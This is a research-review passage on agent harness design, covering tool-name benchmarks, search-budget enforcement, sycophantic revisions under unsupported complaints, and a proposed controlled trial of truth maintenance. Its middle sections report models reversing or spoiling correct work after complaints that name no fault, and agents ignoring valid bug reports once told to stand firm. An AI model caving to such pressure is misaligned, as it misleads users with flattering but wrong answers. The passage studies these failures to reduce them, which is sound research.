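*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) found that agents can build a good record and then fail to reason from it. The agents had to experiment to learn what tools with meaningless names did. Between tasks, the benchmark reassigned some of the names in a cycle. An agent with a good record of what each name did could trace the cycle. For example, if the name that used to read files now lists them, the agent should next test the name that used to list them. Instead, the agents retried assignments that had already failed or tested everything again, and more reasoning mostly led to more searching.

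A persistent memory raised the share of episodes completed under these changes by an average of 14 percentage points across four models, but agents kept using outdated entries unless they pruned them regularly. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in this condition without the memory, so the weakness doesn't always make an agent fail the task.

It is safer to have a program apply the record. The harness can work out the current conclusion itself and compare each proposed action with it. If the model tries to send 90 requests while the record supports a limit of 60, the harness blocks the call and returns the reason.

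### Enforcing a search budget

Agents also fail to act on their own judgment that a search has stopped being useful. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs, and allowed them eight actions per question. The models recognised the failing tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

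Giving the agents more information or instructions didn't fix this. Three small models saw a running count of their own "useless" judgments, but it didn't make them stop. Models followed a stopping rule in the prompt only partly, if at all. Telling the small models how many actions they had mostly made them answer on the last one, and doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the answers to the sixteenth.

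The remedy that worked was a harness that, after five useless results in a row, removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six patterns of tool failure. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted, gained 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The threshold can lower success when a source recovers just after the agent gives up on it.

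This remedy needs a change for the rate-limit agent. Zhang and colleagues made their agents answer from whatever they had, which was often recall, and this agent would recall 100. The harness should instead return the record's current conclusion, or "unresolved" if the record has none.

A program can also detect a stalled search without asking the model. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) describes a run in which an agent alternated between two framings of a question for ten rounds and then answered wrongly. The paper's detector measures how many words a query shares with recent ones and how many of the retrieved passages are new. If queries stay similar and few passages are new for several rounds, the harness makes the agent answer.

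On questions about code repositories, this detector cut one type of agent's token use by 39% and raised its accuracy by 16.2 points. The researchers also tried asking the model whether it was stuck. The agent used 159% more tokens with a cautious prompt than with no check, and with a neutral prompt it stopped too early and lost 5 points of accuracy. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and a current one might be better at judging whether it is stuck.

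### Evidence for writing reasons down first

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) comes closest to a controlled trial of recorded reasons. Before reading a user's reply, the agent privately lists the main claims behind its work, with its confidence in each and the supporting evidence. It also records which options it rejected and why. It then follows a few rules, including never to return to a rejected option unless the reply gives new evidence for it.

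In one test, five Gemini models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no fault. They reversed 744 of 6,074 correct judgments (12.2%) without the list and one of 6,130 with it.

In a smaller test on reports and calculations, agents spoiled 54.7% of correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. Making the list after reading the complaint lowered this only to 45.3%, while making it beforehand lowered it to 12.0%. The agents still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, down from 24. A research agent should therefore update its record before it opens the next page.

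Simply telling agents to stand firm unless the reply gives new evidence had much of the same effect. On one set of coding tasks, four Gemini Flash models reversed 7.6% to 15.5% of their correct judgments with no help, 0.7% to 2.8% with the instruction alone, and 0.2% to 1.7% with the full method. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with the instruction alone than with the full method. The list was more clearly useful for code still in progress, where the instruction led agents to ignore valid bug reports about unfinished parts.

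These results don't show what a truth maintenance system would add. The list has no links between claims, so it can't show which other claims to withdraw when one fails. Most of the mistaken complaints contained no evidence, whereas the rate-limit agent has to deal with a page that gives a figure. The agents also sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later list as though it were a verified fact, which is how a rejected claim gets back into a record.

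### The price of fewer reversals

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of reversing its conclusion on each of 20 turns, whether or not it has a good reason. It will reverse six times on average. If a guard lowers the chance to 5%, the average falls to one.

The same guard slows down corrections. If the agent's first conclusion is wrong, its first reversal takes 3.3 turns on average when the chance of reversal is 30% per turn, and 20 turns when it is 5%. The chance that the agent makes no reversal in 20 turns rises from less than 0.1% to 36%. Fewer reversals don't make the outcome much more predictable, since even at 5% the agent has only a 56% chance of finishing with the conclusion it started with. A guard is worth having only if it blocks bad reversals more often than good ones.

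Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a formula for this trade-off. Let q be the chance that the current answer is right, α the chance that another revision corrects a wrong answer, and β the chance that it spoils a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

(1 − q)α − qβ,

which is negative once q exceeds α / (α + β). With the invented figures from the Bayesian example, the agent is 89% sure of the 60 limit after reading the documentation. If reconsidering would correct a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a right one 10% of the time, the threshold is 75%, and reconsidering without new evidence would lower the agent's chance of being right from 89% to about 83%.

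Real agents lose correct answers this way. When Gao and colleagues had a small model repeatedly revise its repairs to short programs, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. Outdated evidence made the damage worse. A larger model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, compared with 4 when the report described the current version.

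The researchers then tied each report to the version it described, accepted a change only if it passed further tests, and kept the last good version. In that trial, the agent lost no correct programs but repaired fewer faulty ones, and the policy failed the overall standard the researchers had set in advance.

Bui's results show a similar cost when reviewers challenged finished code and hidden tests determined who was right:

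| Model | Correct work spoiled: no list | Correct work spoiled: with list | Valid bug reports left unedited: no list | Valid bug reports left unedited: with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% | 9.1% | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.1% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 38.5% |

Each percentage for valid bug reports is based on only 12 to 38 reports, but the direction is the same for all four models. The list still raised the share of tasks the agents finally passed for every model except Gemini 3.6 Flash.

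Developers can choose how firmly an agent holds its position. *Belief Engine* (2026), a system for simulating debates, has separate settings for how readily an agent takes up evidence and how strongly it stays anchored to its earlier view. The right settings vary by task and should depend on whether abandoning a correct view would do more harm than keeping a wrong one.

A second opinion from a call that doesn't know which path the agent chose may also help. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) showed models the same search results in two ways, as the outcome of their own action and as something they were observing. Among cases where searching again was the right move and a model was right in only one framing, 91.9% of the time it was right as the observer and stuck to its current search path as the agent. A harness could run such a review before any action that is hard to undo, and give the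 reviewer the evidence without the agent's conclusion.

### A controlled trial

A trial of dependency tracking should give every version of the agent the same evidence. If each version ran its own searches, it would read different pages, which might explain any difference in reversals. The harness can deliver a fixed stream of saved tool results over 20 turns. A few turns would contain evidence that should change the conclusion. The rest would contain nothing new, a reworded version of a rejected claim, a copy of an earlier page, or a source that alternates between claims. Before running any agents, the researchers would write down the correct conclusion as of each turn, which could be "unresolved".

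The truth maintenance system should have to beat simpler remedies:

| Baseline | What the agent gets | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every message and tool result | It is the simplest design, but extra text can distract a model |
| Running summary | A short prose note, rewritten each turn | It may preserve enough of the reasons at little cost |
| Newest-source rule | The claim with the latest date, chosen by a program | It settles most conflicts about changed facts |
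| Loop limit | Full context, with an enforced stop | It may prevent most of the waste without any record |
| Stronger model | Full context and a more capable model | It may make the other remedies unnecessary |
| Stand-firm instruction | Full context and one extra rule | It achieved much of the gain in Bui's tests |

Earlier results suggest that some of these will be hard to beat. Kausik and colleagues replaced an agent's history with a note of established facts and open questions. On questions that required several linked facts, this raised one agent's accuracy from 14.4% to 25.9% and another's from 29.6% to 36.8%. Prose notes did better than notes in a rigid data format in 10 of 12 comparisons, partly because the format led the model to fill in "no evidence" for many open questions. A truth maintenance system needs structured entries, so in the trial its program should store them that way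 and give the model a prose version.

Giving the model the full context looks like a weaker approach. In tests by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the current fact. A program needs to apply the newest-source rule, because both models they tested sometimes ignored the rule when it was in the prompt. The rule should also use the date of the content rather than the date of retrieval, because the agent may retrieve an old cached page last.

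Testing the stronger model requires more than counting completed tasks. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that stronger coding models solved more problems but also took more inefficient steps, possibly because they explored more. Agents also undid their own successful edits more often on problems they failed to solve.

The trial needs four main measures:

- **Unjustified reversals:** the share of runs in which the agent changes its conclusion at least once without support from the answer key.
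- **Missed justified reversals:** the share of required changes that the agent fails to make within two turns.
- **Accuracy:** the share of runs that end on the right conclusion.
- **Tokens:** the total for all model calls, including those that extract and match claims.

The first two belong together, because an agent that never changes its mind has no unjustified reversals. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how models' beliefs change over many sessions, gives the example of a model that resists all change, which scores well on consistency but badly on revising its beliefs when the evidence requires it.

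The trial can count cycling separately. To find code that an agent deletes and later restores, *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) looks for an element that is present at turn i, absent at turn j and present again at turn k, where i < j < k. The same test works for conclusions if it also requires that no new evidence for the conclusion arrived between turns j and k. To catch reversals that happen only in the model's reasoning, the trial could use a measure from *Arbor* (2026), which checks each block of reasoning for a reversal of an earlier decision.

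Suppose that 40% of runs with the best baseline contain an unjustified reversal and that a truth maintenance system would lower this to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ = 0.40, p₂ = 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.325. This gives about 152 runs per arm, or 1,064 for all seven arms. Comparing the system with six baselines also creates six chances of a false positive. A simple (Bonferroni) correction for that raises the requirement to about 235 runs per arm.

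Showing that the system doesn't miss many more justified reversals than the baseline requires a larger sample than the basic 152. If the baseline misses 20% of them, ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level requires about 198 justified reversals per arm.

These figures are for independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are correlated. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, each arm would need three times as many runs, so writing more tasks is better than repeating a few. Giving every arm the same tasks and comparing results task by task would recover some of the lost precision.

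The trial should run the truth maintenance system twice, once with links the model extracts and once with links written by hand. Extracted links are often incomplete, so a poor result with them alone would not show whether the method or the extraction was at fault. Adding each guard separately would show which ones reduce reversals and which mainly stop the agent from making revisions it should make.
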